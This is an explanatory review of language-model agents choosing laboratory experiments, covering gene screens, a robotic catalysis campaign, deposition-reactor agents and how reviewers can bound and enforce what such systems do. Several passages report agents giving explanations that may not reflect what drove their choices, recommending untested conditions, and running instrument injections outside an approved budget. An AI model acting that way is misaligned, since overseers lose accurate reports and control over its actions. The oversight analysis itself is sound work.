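The table adds up the hits from all five datasets, using averages of five runs. Picking genes at random found 152.

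| Language model | Hits with real results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 | 195 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 139 | 150 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 265 | 270 |

All three models did slightly better with false results, but the two small ones are weak evidence. Qwen found fewer hits than random picking even with real results, so it had no skill that false results could reduce. Claude is stronger evidence because it found about 75 per cent more hits than random picking with either kind of feedback. This suggests that its advantage came from what it had learned about genes in training.

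Gupta and colleagues also compared the agent with two conventional methods, giving them numerical descriptions of the genes taken from the same language models. One was a Gaussian process, and the other was Linear UCB, which fits a linear model to the results so far and favours genes with a high or uncertain prediction. They conclude that the conventional methods consistently beat the agent, but this is truer of Linear UCB than of the Gaussian process. On one dataset, the Gaussian process found 148 hits, while the agent found at most 39 with either small model. On the other four, the Gaussian process found fewer hits than random picking, so a scientist who had to choose one method in advance could easily have chosen badly.

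### Taking the results away

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models and a different result. The test used 20 CRISPR screens of about 20,000 genes each and gave every method ten rounds of 100 genes. The main score is an enrichment factor, the number of hits found divided by the number expected from random picking. If 3 per cent of genes are hits, 1,000 random genes should contain 30, so a method that finds 120 scores 4.

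Edwards and colleagues removed the results instead of shuffling them, and performance consistently fell. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro dropped from 4.71 to 4.38, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, dropped from 4.00 to 3.65.

| What picked the genes | Enrichment factor | Share of all hits found |
|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 1.04 | 4.9% |
| BioBO, a form of Bayesian optimization | 2.59 | 12.2% |
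| GLM-5.1 without results | 3.65 | 19.1% |
| GLM-5.1 with results | 4.00 | 21.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro without results | 4.38 | 22.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro with results | 4.71 | 24.6% |

These models learn only a little from their results. Both kept about nine tenths of their advantage over random picking when they were given no results. They also beat BioBO comfortably, whereas Gupta and colleagues found that Linear UCB beat the small models. BioBO starts each screen afresh with some general biological information about genes, while the language models start with whatever they learned from the literature.

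The screens date from after 2021, so the models' training data could include papers that report some of the same hits. This would raise the models' scores with or without feedback and make the feedback look less valuable than it would be in a new experiment with no published answer.

### Model, task or prompt?

The two findings differ less than they seem to. In Edwards and colleagues' test, the models scored 7 to 9 per cent lower without the results. In Gupta and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found between 10 per cent fewer and 4 per cent more hits with real results than with shuffled ones, depending on the dataset. With that much variation, a 7 per cent gain from feedback could easily go unnoticed.

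Newer models are a likely reason for the remaining difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and the models in the later test are about two years newer. Edwards and colleagues also gave their models twice as many rounds, and so more chances to use earlier results. Neither group ran the same model through both tests, so we can't separate the effect of newer models from that of extra rounds. The difference between shuffling and removing results does not help explain the gap. A model that relies on feedback should do worse with false results than with missing ones, so Gupta and colleagues' test, which shuffled the results, should have produced the larger drop.

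How the software presents the results probably matters too. Random results did hurt the GPT-4o method of Ramos and colleagues, whose software showed the model a few similar past experiments at a time and had it predict one number. BioDiscoveryAgent put the history in the prompt and had the model choose a whole batch of genes. An older model can apparently use data well when ordinary software selects the relevant part and the question is narrow. The tasks were different, though, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

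Edwards and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gilles Wainrib and colleagues as conflicting with Gupta and colleagues' conclusion. They also ran the Wainrib group's method, ICBR-EF, on their own screens, where its enrichment factor was 2.76, well below that of Gemini-3.1-Pro without any results. A method designed to learn from feedback can therefore still perform worse than a strong model using only its background knowledge.

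### A robot, a model and four chemists

All of these tests use old results looked up in a table. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, Yeow, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model with chemists in a working laboratory at the University of Liverpool. The aim was to find the mixture that makes the most hydrogen from water under simulated sunlight. A mobile robot carried the vials between stations that weighed powders, dispensed liquids, lit the samples and measured the gas.

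The researchers wrote the specification as a JSON file with 25 possible ingredients: four organic light absorbers numbered 1 to 4, twelve inorganic powders, a platinum salt, three compounds that supply electrons, three surfactants, an acid and a base. Each vial could hold up to 5 millilitres of liquid, in steps of 0.25, and up to 10 milligrams of powder, in steps of 0.2. A mixture could have at most ten ingredients, needed at least one light absorber, and could not contain both the acid and the base. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 received this file, ten files of background material and instructions for handling noisy measurements. It then proposed 16 mixtures at a time.

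GPT-5.1 ran 23 batches, or 368 experiments, before the comparison began. Its best mixture from this period contained absorber 2, the platinum salt, ascorbic acid and the surfactant SDS. That combination seems to have come mostly from the experimental results, since when the researchers restarted the model from scratch 20 times, it made up only 2 of 320 opening proposals.

From this shared starting point, the chemists and the model each had ten more batches, or 160 experiments. The model ran its campaign twice. Afterwards, the researchers made the best mixture from each campaign 15 times and measured how fast it produced hydrogen.

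| Campaign | Different mixtures tried | Average rate (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' mixture was the most active on average and the most consistent. It was 22 per cent better than the mixture from the model's second run, a difference too large to be measurement noise. It was 8 per cent better than the mixture from the first run, but that difference is a little under two standard errors and could be due to chance. The chemists also had the model's 368 results to work from, including the discovery that SDS helped, so the experiment compares two ways of finishing a search that a model had started. None of the project's 912 experiments came from a conventional optimizer, so we can't tell how well Bayesian optimization would have done.

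Four chemists spent 34.65 person-hours on their campaign, or about 13 minutes of thought per experiment. This total excludes the time people spent looking after the model, which a person had to restart in four of the ten batches of its second run.

### How the chemists searched differently

The chemists planned their first 96 experiments together to test ten hypotheses, and repeated many of the mixtures three times. They revised the plan after each later batch. The model could revise its plan after every 16 experiments, so it had more chances to learn, but it took less advantage of them.

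The chemists' hypotheses show gaps in the model's search. In 368 experiments, the model had never combined eight of the twelve powders with an organic absorber, or used more than 2 milligrams of powder or 1 millilitre of SDS solution in a mixture. Filling some of these gaps helped little, since the chemists' best mixture contained no powder. The gain came from absorber 4, which that mixture combined with three to four times as much platinum solution as the model's best early recipe. Absorber 4 appeared in 129 of the project's 912 experiments. The chemists planned more than half of those, although they ran only 160 experiments in total.

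At the start of the first run's final ten batches, the researchers told the model to look for substantial improvements and not to optimize too narrowly around the current best, but it did not do much of this. The researchers sorted the 89 hypotheses the model wrote across that campaign into seven themes, and the largest, with 30 hypotheses, was about repeating the best-known combination. Part of the repetition came from the researchers' instructions on noise, which asked for repeat measurements. The chemists also repeated a lot, and used their entire last batch to retest three mixtures.

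Edwards and colleagues saw a similar pattern with genes. Within a single screen, Gemini-3.1-Pro's choices covered the equivalent of about 35 groups of biological pathways, compared with 57 for random picking. The model searched a narrow region each time, but it chose different groups in different screens, so it was not simply listing famous genes. It found hits quickly in the early rounds and more slowly later.

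### Mistakes within the rules

Yeow and colleagues classified the errors in the model's logs. The model made one of them before the first experiment. The literature suggested at least 15 per cent platinum relative to the light absorber, but the model counted the whole mass of the platinum salt as platinum. The salt is only about 40 per cent platinum, so a mixture that the model calculated at 15 per cent would have contained about 6 per cent. The error affected every sample, and it recurred in most of the repeat starts in which the model attempted the calculation. The chemists later got their best mixture partly by using more platinum.

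Other errors came and went during the campaign:

- Batch 13 was an exact copy of batch 12, which used up 16 experiments.
- After batch 15, the model described the amount of SDS as having little effect near the optimum. In fact, using half as much had cut hydrogen production nearly in half. It took until batch 19 to identify this.
- In batch 29 of the first run, the model went back to 0.5 millilitres of platinum solution, the best amount under the earlier 60-minute lighting, although 1.25 millilitres was better under the current conditions. All the remaining batches suffered.

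Yeow and colleagues attribute the copied batch to a failure of the model's data-analysis tool. They attribute the platinum lapse to both that tool and the limited amount of text the model can work with at once. They reran the last four batches with a new prompt, but two of the four again used the old platinum amount, and the rerun found no better mixture than the original run.

None of these errors broke a rule in the specification. Every mixture was within the volume limits, and the specification explicitly allowed a duplicate batch, so software that checked proposals against it would have passed them all. The model corrected some of its own mistakes, usually by the next batch. Chemists found the ones that lasted by reading its reasoning and comparing it with the data.

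The model also had less information than the chemists. It received only the size of each hydrogen reading. The chemists saw in the raw traces that the peaks were splitting, a sign that strong samples were overloading the detector, so they shortened the lighting time from 60 to 15 minutes. They could also see changes in the liquid that the model had no data on. For example, adding SDS increased the particle size from tens of nanometres to several micrometres.

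GPT-5.1 is a 2025 model, and newer ones may lose track of their own results less often. But a better memory would not have corrected the platinum calculation or let the model see the split peaks.

### Combining a model with an optimizer

A language model tends to be strongest at the start of a search, when there are few results to learn from, and a statistical method gets better as results build up. Several groups have therefore tried to use both.

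Gupta and colleagues' version, LLMNN, asks the model for five promising genes per round. Software then fills the batch with the untested genes most similar to those five, according to a separate measure of similarity, and keeps a list so that no gene is tested twice. With the newer Claude 4 Sonnet, the better of two versions found 454 hits across the five datasets. An agent built on the same model, with a tool for finding similar genes but without this bookkeeping, found 293. The total fell to 240 when random genes replaced the model's five suggestions, so the model's knowledge contributed to the result. Linear UCB, which uses no language model, found 421 hits and was ahead on three of the five datasets.

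The method did less well on molecules. In a search for molecules with a high ionization energy, Linear UCB found 283 hits, while the best version of LLMNN found about 200. Gupta and colleagues had expected language models to help more with genes, a short and well-studied list, than with the enormous number of possible molecules. Most self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science search spaces more like the molecular one.

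LLMNN also did poorly on Edwards and colleagues' screens, with an enrichment factor of 2.39, compared with 4.71 for Gemini-3.1-Pro alone. Edwards and colleagues trained a neural network, AssayFormer, on 1,349 earlier screens so that it could learn how the results in one screen should change which genes to test next. In their hybrid method, a language model picks the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer picks them for the other seven. AssayFormer alone scored 4.83. The hybrid scored 5.67 and found 27.7 per cent of all hits after testing about 5 per cent of the genes.

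Few laboratories could copy this directly. AssayFormer's score more than doubled as the number of training screens rose from one to 1,349, and hardly any chemistry group has records of that many past campaigns on one type of problem. The hybrid has so far worked only on stored data.

BORA, a hybrid from the Liverpool group, needs no such archive because it pairs a language model with ordinary Bayesian optimization. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (2026) compares five models in this role: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test problems were a hydrogen-producing mixture with ten variables and a simulated throw in the ball game pétanque with seven. The hybrids beat Bayesian optimization alone, mostly in the early stages, when the model's hypotheses gave the search a better starting point.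 The hybrid using o3 had the strongest results.

The language model alone sometimes beat both the hybrids and the plain optimizer, according to *Can We Automate Scientific Reasoning in Closed Loop Experiments*, a University of Liverpool news item about the paper. The model did best when it proposed one experiment at a time and saw the result before choosing the next. Qin and colleagues' agent also worked that way, but in the catalysis campaign the model had to propose 16 mixtures at once in a space with 25 ingredients, which may partly explain why it did worse there. The one-at-a-time results may not apply to a laboratory whose robot runs large batches.

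The evidence supports using a language model to choose the first experiments and another method, or a person, to choose the later ones. It also supports keeping the record of results outside the model, as LLMNN and BO-MCP do. The case is weaker for small, smooth problems like the dyes, where a current model has done well alone.

### What people had already decided

None of these studies let the model decide what to search. Gupta and colleagues and Edwards and colleagues supplied lists of genes and fixed what counted as a hit. The two BORA problems had predefined variables. In the catalysis campaign, people chose the 25 ingredients, the limits and the objective, and they changed the lighting time when the detector overloaded. A model that uses its results poorly might still write a good specification, because that depends more on background knowledge, and these models have a lot of it. But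 it could also make errors like the platinum one before any experiment has run.

The Liverpool data give an idea of how much the ingredient list can matter. After the campaign, the chemists tried two surfactants from outside the list of 25 ingredients in the model's best early mixture. Averaged over five repeats each, the mixture produced 93 micromoles of hydrogen per hour with SDS, and 99 and 108 with the two replacements. The better replacement raised output by 16 per cent, twice the gap between the chemists' final mixture and the model's best. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but no method for choosing experiments could have found that improvement using only the original ingredients. A model asked to draw up the list might have included a second SDS-like surfactant, or it might have left out SDS. In half of its cold starts without the background files, the model had found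 a paper warning against SDS.

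## Can a reviewer know beforehand what the system will attempt?

The ingredient list that kept the Liverpool model from finding a better surfactant also limited what it could do wrong. A safety officer who read Yeow and colleagues' file before the first batch would have known that only the listed ingredients could go into a vial. If the researchers had only asked the model to find the mixture that makes the most hydrogen, the officer would have had to review that goal without a list of possible ingredients.

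### Reviewing a parameter space

Even without any powder, the file's limits and its six rules about combinations permit about 357 million mixtures, but a reviewer only needs to work out the extremes. The platinum solution contains 0.0072 milligrams of salt per millilitre, so a vial filled with 5 millilitres would hold 0.036 milligrams, and a batch of 16 such vials would hold less than 0.6. The hydrochloric acid is 1,200 times more dilute than the concentrated acid it comes from, and no proposal can make it stronger.

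These limits hold only if something enforces them. Three of the six rules are given as numbers that software can add up and compare, such as the limit of 5 millilitres on the total volume. The other three, including the ban on mixing acid and base, are each given as a sentence with the label "nonlinear". A reviewer would have to inspect the laboratory's software to find out whether anything checks them.

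A rule's name can also mislead a reviewer. The rule named "No Acid and Base Simultaneously" covers only hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide, so the file allows ascorbic acid alongside sodium hydroxide. The chemists planned this combination to test whether partly neutralized ascorbic acid would supply electrons better. It is harmless at these concentrations, but someone who had read only the rule's name would have expected the software to refuse it.

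Checking the extremes does not reveal every hazard, as with reagents that react only when mixed. Atomic layer deposition, for example, grows a thin film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn, purging the chamber after each. If each dose and each purge must last between 0 and 10 seconds, a reviewer who checks the extremes will notice that a purge of zero lets the two gases meet. But a reactor with eight gas channels has 28 possible pairs of gases, and the time limits do not show which pairs are dangerous together.

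### What approving a prompt approves

A prompt does not define a set of experiments in this way, so approving it means approving every specification the model might derive from it. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes a test that shows the difference. Yanguas-Gil and colleagues connected language models to a deposition reactor through a small set of commands. Some requests named the gases, as in "Grow ten cycles of TMA/water", where TMA is trimethylaluminium. Others named only the result, as in "Grow ten cycles of alumina", so the model had to work out which gases to use. Software then compared the model's command with the correct one, so the test did not require growing any films.

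With the first kind of wording, a reviewer can predict the command from the reactor's list of channels. The request for alumina doesn't rule out any gases by itself. In a reactor with eight channels, the model could choose any of 56 ordered pairs of gases, limited only by which gases are installed.

The scores in this table run from 0 to 1 and average several runs.

| Model | Request names the gases | Request names only the film |
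|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Average of all nine models tested | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Six of the nine models made no mistakes with direct instructions, so the models rarely departed from an explicit request. When they had to infer the gases, they did worse on processes uncommon in the literature and on counterintuitive ones, such as using an oxidizing gas to grow a pure metal. A reviewer may also find these cases the hardest to predict. None of the models is newer than 2025, and current ones may score higher.

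The commands available to the model also affect what a reviewer can foresee. In the deposition study, a command contained little more than the channels and the number of cycles, so a reviewer could list the possible mistakes. Yanguas-Gil contrasts this with an agent that controls an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a fine probe. Mandal and colleagues gave that agent a tool that directly runs Python code written by the model. A reviewer of that system would have to consider everything a program could make the microscope do.

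### What Bayesian optimization leaves open

It is hard to guess which experiment the optimizer will choose next, even when the parameter space is written down, because small changes in the data can change the choice. In the earlier dye example, mixture A had an expected improvement of 0.0054 and mixture B had 0.0084, so the robot made B. If the earlier measurements had led the model to predict an error of 0.040 for A instead of 0.045, A's expected improvement would have been 0.0100 and the robot would have made A. That 0.005 difference in predicted error is less than a quarter of the error the manufacturer allows for the plate reader at that absorbance.

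A reviewer can find out what the optimizer would do in a given situation by entering invented results and seeing which mixture it proposes next. The same software should propose the same mixture when given the same data, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the software's random draws). This check takes some effort and covers only the results the reviewer thought to invent.

A reviewer can calculate exact probabilities for the starting design. In the dye problem, mixtures with more than 200 microlitres of red dye lie in one corner of the tetrahedron, which makes up $(50/250)^3 = 0.008$ of its volume. If the software draws 12 starting mixtures uniformly at random from the whole tetrahedron, the chance that at least one lands in that corner is $1 - 0.992^{12}$, or about 9 per cent. No such simple formula exists for the later mixtures.

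### Twenty restarts of the same campaign

To find out how much a language model's plans vary, Yeow and colleagues restarted GPT-5.1 repeatedly from identical conditions. It planned the first batch 20 times without the ten files of background material and 20 times with them. It also planned batch 24 20 times, with the files and the results of the first 23 batches. Each plan contained 16 mixtures, for a total of 320 under each set of conditions. Nobody made these mixtures in the laboratory.

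| | Batch 1, no files | Batch 1, with files | Batch 24, with files and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance between the centres of two runs' batches | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Runs that proposed the surfactant SDS at least once | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Mixtures that combined absorber 2, ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS | 1 of 320 | 2 of 320 | 194 of 320 |

The centre of a batch is the average of its 16 mixtures, and distances are measured with all 25 ingredients on a common scale. The plans became more alike as the model received more information. Even at batch 1, the runs overlapped heavily, with two mixtures from different runs only 12 to 15 per cent further apart, on average, than two from the same run. So a reviewer who had seen 20 plans would have had a fair idea of the general area the next one would cover.

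The reviewer would have been less sure about individual ingredients. Of the 20 runs with the files, 14 proposed SDS. Without the files, much depended on what the model found in its literature search. Only five of those 20 runs found the most relevant paper on these light absorbers, while all 20 runs with the files used it.

Runs that missed the paper tended to aim for about 2 to 10 milligrams, an amount suited to a different, bulk form of the material. The written limits kept them from reaching it, because a vial filled with the most concentrated absorber suspension contains only 0.45 milligrams. The reviewer could not have predicted which runs would aim too high, but could have known in advance that the mistake would be small.

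### What 20 clean runs can rule out

Suppose a reviewer is worried about one particular experiment, runs the planning step 20 times, and never sees it. If the system proposes the experiment with probability $p$ in each independent run, the chance of 20 clean runs is $(1-p)^{20}$. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139$$

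So a system that never proposes the unwanted experiment in 20 test runs could still propose it in as many as about 14 per cent of runs. Lowering that limit below 1 per cent takes 299 runs without the proposal, and lowering it below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The limit is also for a single planning step. At 14 per cent per batch, a campaign of ten independent batches would have a 78 per cent chance of including the experiment at least once.

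The Liverpool data contain a real example, though the experiment was useful rather than dangerous. The model's best recipe combined absorbers 2 and 4 with ascorbic acid, platinum and SDS. That combination appeared in none of the 40 restarts at batch 1, with or without the files, but in three of the 20 restarts at batch 24 (95 per cent interval roughly 3 to 38 per cent). If it had been hazardous, a reviewer who tested only the opening batch would have had no warning, because the model's proposals changed as it received results.

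The 320 mixtures should not be counted as independent trials, because mixtures from the same run tend to share ingredients. For example, one run without the files put triethanolamine, a compound that supplies electrons, into all 16 of its mixtures. Treating the mixtures as independent would wrongly lower the limit from 14 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

More runs are affordable if a simulation replaces the laboratory. In Qin and colleagues' dye campaigns, the language model cost about $7 per campaign, so 299 simulated campaigns would cost about $2,100, and the optimizer would need about two days of computing. This works for mixing dyes, where a simulation can be accurate, but a laboratory usually runs a campaign because nobody can predict the results well. No number of test runs gives as strong an assurance as an enforced rule, which reduces the rate to zero if the rule is correct and the software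 works.

### Ten runs on a simulated reactor

*Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) tested agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in a simulated deposition reactor. Each agent had to find the shortest doses of the two gases that still gave nearly full growth in each cycle. Each extra second of dose adds less growth than the one before. In one of the simulated processes, if the second dose is long enough, a first dose of $t$ seconds gives a fraction $1 - e^{-t}$ of full growth, which is 86 per cent after 2 seconds, 95 per cent after 3 and 99 per cent after 5.

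Yanguas-Gil ran each condition ten times. The table shows the results for a process in which both gases react slowly. The prompt included a starting guess for both doses, either 0.2 or 2 seconds.

| Model | Starting guess | Average first dose | Standard deviation | Average growth, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.2 s | 3.2 s | 1.0 s | 92% |
| o3 | 2 s | 5.3 s | 0.9 s | 99% |
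| GPT-5 | 0.2 s | 2.5 s | 0.9 s | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 2 s | 5.5 s | 0.8 s | 99% |

The agent reported success in all 40 of these runs. With GPT-5, changing only the starting guess in the prompt more than doubled the dose the agent recommended, and few people who approve a starting guess would expect it to affect the answer that much. Identical runs also varied widely. In the two conditions with the shorter guess, the spread was about a third of the average dose.

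Quite different doses can give nearly the same film, so across all the processes the median run came within 2 per cent of full growth. But a reviewer needs to know the doses and the number of experiments to work out how much gas the campaign will use or how long it will occupy the reactor. For the slow process with the short guess, o3 used 26 experiments on average, with a standard deviation of 6.

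The searches followed no fixed plan. In ten runs of a faster process, with the same prompt and guess, o3 explored outwards from the guess in four, varied one dose while holding the other constant in four, and mixed these approaches in two. In a test based on a children's parlour game, *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) also found that results depended strongly on the path an agent took.

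In three of the ten runs, the agent also recommended doses it had never tested. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,078 chemistry tasks for AI agents, guards against this in its optimization tasks by giving a zero to any agent that reports untested conditions.

Yanguas-Gil deliberately gave the agents very little information, so these results describe a basic system. In another test, hints about the process reduced the number of experiments from 21 to about 14 but barely changed the spread in the final doses. Letting the agent reread its earlier reasoning did not make much difference either. An optimizer with random starting experiments would also vary from run to run, and the study did not include one for comparison.

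### Do written reasons help the reviewer?

Supporters of language models can reply that a model gives reasons for the experiments it proposes, and this is a real advantage. A chemist may recognize a mistake in a written explanation of why a mixture should work, whereas an expected improvement of 0.0084 gives her no chemical reason to object. In the Liverpool campaign, GPT-5.1 gave each hypothesis a name, a rationale and a confidence rating, and the chemists found its persistent errors by reading its reasoning. But how much these reasons help a reviewer beforehand depends on when the model writes them, whether they match what it does, and whether anyone reads them.

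The Liverpool hypotheses came with each batch, so a person could have read them before the robot started. But nobody could have read the reasons for batch 24 at the beginning of the campaign, because the model had not written them yet. Yanguas-Gil's basic agent planned afresh from the measurements at each step, without seeing its earlier plans, so a strategy it described in the first step did not commit it to anything in the third. Code has the same limit, because a reviewer can read the program for the next experiment when the program for the one after that may not exist yet.

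The reasons may also leave out the step that contains the error. Only seven of the 20 Liverpool restarts with background files included a calculation of the platinum loading, the step that went wrong in the real campaign. A chemist reading the reasoning in the other 13 would have had no calculation to correct.

One advantage of an acquisition value over a written reason is that it determines the choice. Anyone with the surrogate model's prediction and uncertainty can recompute the score and confirm that the chosen experiment had the highest one. A language model's explanation is more text from the same model, and the choice may depend on something else. Gupta and colleagues did not study explanations, but their agent did about as well with false results as with real ones, so an explanation that cited those results would probably have misdescribed what guided the agent's choices.

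A more ordinary error can also make the system's action differ from its text. Yanguas-Gil's agent worked in two steps. One call to the model wrote an analysis, and a second call turned it into a structured request for the reactor. In one run, the second call misread the analysis as concluding that the process did not level off with longer doses, and the agent stopped. A reviewer who had approved the analysis would not have expected the agent to stop.

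Even sound reasoning can rest on a poor choice of experiments. In another test, Yanguas-Gil added steady background growth to the simulated process, so that longer doses always gave a thicker film. The agent was supposed to notice this, and did so in three, six and five of ten runs at the three levels of background growth. Yanguas-Gil found that the agent's explanations were largely correct given the data, but that runs which had tried only short doses tended to miss the problem. A reviewer would have had to ask which experiments were missing, and the agent's explanation does not help much with that.

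Similarly, a reviewer who checks a log only for failed steps can miss invalid results. In the Crucible tests, Liu and colleagues found that agents often submitted chemically invalid answers even though their software had run without errors. For example, a quantum-chemical calculation with the wrong spin state can finish normally and return a plausible energy.

Reading time depends on the size of the campaign. The Liverpool model wrote 89 hypotheses over 33 batches, fewer than three per batch, so a chemist could read each batch's hypotheses in a few minutes. If a biochemist spent ten minutes on the notes for each plate in the GPT-5 protein campaign, it would take 80 hours by Smith and colleagues' count of 480 plates, or about 97 hours by OpenAI's count of 580. Those two or more working weeks are feasible in a six-month project, but only if someone is assigned to do the reading. The individual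 recipes would still be unread.

Written reasons are therefore most useful for judging the next batch in a small campaign. They are much less useful for deciding whether to let a system run unattended for a month, because most of them do not exist yet when the reviewer has to decide.

### What another laboratory would need to repeat the campaign

Other scientists need more records to repeat a campaign when a language model has made the decisions. For an optimizer, the parameter space, the results in order, the software versions, the settings and the random seed are normally enough to recompute each proposal. According to Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, a record of a model's decision should include the model's version, its exact input, its settings, the rule that turned its output into a decision, and the resulting action. Alnasir also points out that software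 containers, which package a program with the other software it needs, do not capture most of this.

The Liverpool campaign shows how much the "exact input" can involve.

| Record | Why a repeat needs it | In the Liverpool campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Every version of the prompt | Instructions can change partway | The researchers added instructions after batch 20 and again before batch 24 |
| Model version and settings | Another model may plan differently | GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort |
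| Files the model could read | They change what it proposes | Ten background files, plus a log that grew after every batch |
| Pages found by searching | A later search may return others | Without the files, only a quarter of restarts found the key paper |
| Code the model wrote | An analysis error can affect later batches | Code for analysing the results |
| Amounts the robot dispensed | They can differ from the amounts requested | The log recorded the dispensed amounts, and the requested amounts were in a separate record |

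Yeow and colleagues' software saved a complete copy of the campaign after every batch, including the prompts, files and hypotheses, which made the 20 restarts at batch 24 possible. Few campaigns keep records this thorough, and a laboratory that had saved only the opening prompt could not have run the test.

Even with a complete copy, repeating a campaign reproduces the conditions but not the decisions. All 20 restarts at batch 24 began from the same saved state, yet they proposed different mixtures. Someone who repeats the campaign can check whether the original batch looks typical of the model's proposals, as Yeow and colleagues did, but cannot expect to get the same batch. If the company that runs the model withdraws it, the saved outputs would still show what the model decided, but nobody could test how often it would have decided differently.

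Differences in wording add to the problem. The Liverpool model's two final runs started from the same 23 batches but used differently worded instructions, so the gap between their best mixtures could come from chance, the wording or both. In the review, Yanguas-Gil says it is an open question how sensitive agents in materials synthesis are to small changes in phrasing, and describes work on tools to measure this.

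Repeating the chemistry is easier than repeating the decisions, because another laboratory can make the best mixture from a list of amounts without using the model. Yeow and colleagues used one batch of light absorbers for the first 20 rounds and a second for the rest, and replaced their stock solutions at least every four days. The other laboratory would also need these details, whether a person, an optimizer or a language model had chosen the experiments.

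## Can the model draft the specification and a person approve it?

A laboratory can accept a goal in natural language and still give a safety officer a list of limits to read. A language model drafts the specification, and a person reviews and approves it instead of writing it. Ordinary software then refuses any request outside the specification, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following the limits.

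### From a sentence to enforced limits

The chemist who wanted a high yield "without wasting catalyst" could run her campaign this way.

1. She types the goal in her own words.
2. The model fills in a draft with a field for each variable, its bounds, the objective, the budget and the stopping rule. If it can't settle a value, it asks her.
3. She reads the draft, changes what she disagrees with, and approves it.
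4. The model or an optimizer proposes each experiment as a structured request. Software compares the request with the approved values, then passes it to the equipment or returns an error.
5. The software logs the draft, the approval, every request and refusal, and the results.

Part of the draft might look like this.

| Field | Drafted value | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 40 to 90 °C | The model's assumption |
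| Reaction time | 10 to 120 minutes | The model's assumption |
| Catalyst | 1 to 3 per cent | The model's reading of "without wasting" |
| Objective | Highest yield, measured by chromatography | Her sentence and the instrument available |
| Budget | 30 runs | The model's assumption |

Her sentence fitted 36 different specifications, and the approved draft is only one of them. If the model later requests 95 °C, the software compares that with the 90 °C limit and refuses, however good the model's reasons are. Few systems would include the last column, but it would show her which numbers she didn't choose and should therefore read most carefully.

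### The Toronto chromatography system

Liu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried this arrangement on a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and then weighs the molecules in each part. They wanted to join two molecules of p-toluidine into an azo compound, a type of molecule common in dyes. The reaction needs an oxidant, but some oxidants turn p-toluidine into other products, so measuring how much starting material has disappeared doesn't show how much azo compound has formed.

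The agent proposed the screen and chemists reviewed it. The screen covered six oxidant systems at four loadings each, from 0.5 to 4 equivalents, plus four controls, making 28 wells. People pipetted the reactions by hand and left them for 16 hours. The agent then had to decide which wells to inject into the instrument and in what order, and to interpret the results.

Before a campaign could start, the agent turned the researcher's message into a set of limits, which appeared in the chat on a card with approve and deny buttons. Software could enforce only some of the limits.

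| Limit on the card | In the oxidant screen | What software can check in a request |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find the well with the most product | Nothing |
| Metric | Product signal divided by the signal of a reference compound added to every well | Nothing |
| Method | One fixed seven-minute separation | Whether the method matches |
| Injection volume | 0.2 microlitres | Whether the volume is allowed |
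| Budget | 20 injections at first | How many remain |
| Wells | Registered wells on the plate | Whether the well is on the list |

One approval covered the whole campaign, so the agent did not need permission for each injection. The researcher also had an emergency stop and a switch that allowed or blocked the agent's use of the instrument.

Three separate programs checked each request. The first, running alongside the agent, compared the request with the approved limits and checked the switch and the emergency stop. The second confirmed that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project. The third, on the instrument's own computer, held its own list of approved methods and checked whether the instrument was free. The agent had no other route to the instrument, and it could not delete records or alter its call history.

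After each injection, a background program copied the data and woke the agent, which reread the saved records before choosing the next well. This let the campaign run unattended. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, and in that time the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

### What the software refused

The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's requests, all in the first 52 minutes.

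| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| A campaign already existed for the plate | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |
| The queue was full | 1 |

The agent responded sensibly to these errors. For example, when the software blocked its injection because the switch was off, the agent posted the request in the chat and the researcher turned the switch on.

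None of the 12 requests asked for a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection beyond the budget. The refusals therefore show that the software could manage a queue and wait for a person, but not how well it would have enforced the limits on the card. Deliberately trying to break each limit would have tested that more directly. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign either.

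The approved budget also covered only 20 of the agent's 31 injections. The agent had run the other 11 as single injections before the researcher approved the campaign. These required only the switch and did not count towards the limit, so a reviewer who used the card to estimate instrument time would have missed them.

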